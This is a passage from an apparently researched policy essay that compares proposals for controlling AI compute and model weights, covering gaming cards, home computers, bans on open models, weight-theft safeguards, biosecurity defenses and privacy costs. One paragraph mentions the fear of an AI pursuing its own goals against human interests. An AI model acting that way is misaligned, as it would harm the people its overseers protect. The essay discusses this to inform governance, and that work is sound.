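Slower connections between cards would affect gamers much less, because nearly all games use a single card, which would work as well as before. Nvidia had already left the fast link between cards out of the RTX 4090. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so Scher and colleagues suggest using slow cables to restrict a data center to inference. Slow connections would likewise make gaming cards harder to combine into a cluster. This would help while training takes hundreds of cards, but not once a single card is enough.

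Giving gaming cards less memory would also hamper training. Training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a card with 8 GB can train a model of at most 500 million parameters. But the same card could still run a trained model with 8 billion parameters. The limit would also affect gamers, since demanding games increasingly need more than 8 GB, and it could be evaded, since workshops in China already add memory to gaming cards.

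Game consoles come closest to meeting the plan's requirements. They run demanding games well but rarely run AI, because they accept only programs that the manufacturer has approved. A similar lock on PC graphics cards would restrict scientists, video editors and programmers to approved programs. It would also have to be harder for owners to bypass than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining was. Without such a lock, manufacturers can make new cards harder to combine, but they cannot make a fast gaming card that is useless for AI.

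### Keeping dangerous models off home machines

A gaming card that can run a dangerous model is harmless in practice if its owner cannot get such a model. Barnett thinks it would be far easier to prevent such models than to contain them.

Plan A would allow stronger models under supervision but keep their weights from the public. After 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training new models for open release. Nobody would search private computers for existing open models. Astral Codex Ten calls this a real loss of freedom, but possibly a small one. The latest open models cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may be unwilling to give away models that cost $10 billion.

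The plan's ban may come too late. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten predicted that open models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. The US government had temporarily banned Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards, but users can remove the safeguards from an open model. If models this capable are dangerous enough to restrict, the plan would leave about three years in which anyone could download equally capable ones.

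Governments would also have to prevent the theft of model weights. Astral Codex Ten describes data centers with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards who search people for memory sticks. For a 1 TB model, the size of today's leading open models, the connection would have to be limited to about 13 kilobits per second for copying to take 20 years. That is slower than a dial-up modem. A site could not serve many customers at that speed, so this protection would be realistic only for much larger models or for sites closed to the public.

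Customers can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, without stealing its weights. The AI Futures Project says research is needed on better ways to limit the gains from distillation. Until somebody finds them, the safest policy for home computers is to keep the most dangerous abilities out of public services as well as open models.

In reply to its critics, the AI Futures Project said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open models. That may be true for the balance between the United States and China, since both can download open models for free and neither gains an advantage over the other. But for home computers, the ban is one of the most important parts of the plan.

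### Strengthening defenses instead

Better defenses reduce the harm that a dangerous model can do wherever it runs. They also protect against people who do harm without AI, and governments can build them without knowing when each kind of machine will become dangerous. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends investing in resilience to AI.

Some defenses can use a bottleneck. Somebody who wants to make a virus from a computer file usually has to order DNA, and the companies that make it can check each order against known dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. There are far fewer of these companies than computers. But an attacker may need only one company that does not check, and laboratories can buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins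 had slipped past screening software. Even after its developers improved the software, it missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work.

In software, AI can find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, though repairs reach only the people who install them.

Scher and colleagues support such work but consider it insufficient, partly because some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may stay cheaper than any defense. They add that superintelligent AI could produce entirely new threats, such as advanced nanotechnology or unfamiliar forms of psychological manipulation, which nobody can prepare for in detail. Their main fear is an AI that pursues its own goals against human interests, and checks on DNA orders would block only one of the ways it could do harm.

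The value of a defense also depends on how many machines remain. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each owner has a one-in-a-million chance per year of making a dangerous model, and that each such model leads to one attempted attack. With 10 million unmonitored cards, there would be ten attempts a year. Defenses that stopped 90% of them would still leave a 63% chance of at least one success a year, and reducing that chance to 1% would require stopping 99.9%. With 100,000 cards, stopping 90% would be enough to reach 1%, so partial defenses combined with a partial reduction in machines can achieve what neither could alone.

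The AI Futures Project imagines spending $100 trillion on defense in the mid-2030s, paid for by an AI-driven boom. It has not worked out how to spend the money and invites others to work that out. The spending would include biology, computer security and protection against AI persuasion.

### Privacy, freedom and which machines the plans cover

Monitoring private computers could reveal what people read, write and say to one another. A specialist who advised the US government on chip export controls argues that even strict control of AI chips would give dangerous power to whoever ran it, and could help a government become permanently authoritarian. The specialist considers uranium a poor precedent because officials can control it without watching anyone who uses the electricity it generates. AI chips do their users' work directly, so preventing misuse involves looking at a lot of legitimate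 activity. The specialist thinks such severe controls would probably create more risk than they removed.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares Plan A's chip rules to those for prescription drugs such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register, accept inspections and keep records of sales, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He expects the plan to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent and to make the AI chip industry one of the more heavily regulated in the United States. He concedes that the drug rules frustrate doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but he doesn't think they have turned the country into a surveillance state.

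The comparison is reasonable for a few factories and large data centers, because officials would be regulating only a few companies. It would not apply to searching homes for gaming cards, because millions of people own them. Alexander's own essay contains a better comparison for that, the ban on cocaine, which he blames for police raids without warning and street searches.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different privacy problem inside the data centers. Under Plan A, governments could read what passes through most AI systems. The plan would reserve up to 100,000 H100-equivalents for services that keep no record of users' conversations. Up to 100 million H100-equivalents would have a weaker form of that protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. Since the plan also bans new open models, people who wanted the best AI would have to use monitored machines. The AI Futures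 Project replied that surveillance would be worse under most other plans, because fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI, and that Plan A could allow much more private use.

Much of the dispute comes from the two sides discussing different machines, as the table shows.

| Proposal | AI chips in data centers | New consumer chips | Computers already in homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Inspectors monitor their use | Countries track exports to nonmembers | No monitoring below the cluster limits |
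| Plan A | Owners register; governments can inspect and halt the chips | Permits or redesign if output nears twice today's level | Owners keep them without a license |
| Universal oversight | Overseers monitor their use | Manufacturers add governance features | Governments register, retrofit, buy or confiscate those that become dangerous |

Alexander is replying to people who think that Plan A would require a license for a laptop. He does not address there the worry about private conversations with AI in data centers, or defend monitoring home computers, which he does not propose. He accepts that stopping technological progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions." He would rather slow it with little sacrifice and use the agreement before academic hardware can train dangerous AI.

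Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse their treaty, and propose narrow powers, international control and openness as safeguards. They think the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument supports preventing superintelligence, but not inspecting home computers, which they hope research restrictions will make unnecessary.

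Those restrictions would also limit freedom. Tens of thousands of researchers could face interviews, monitoring software on their work computers and limits on what they may publish. Monitoring every computer able to do dangerous work could eventually affect billions of people. But if a secret team with eight H100s can still make important advances, governments may feel pressure both to restrict researchers and to monitor computers.
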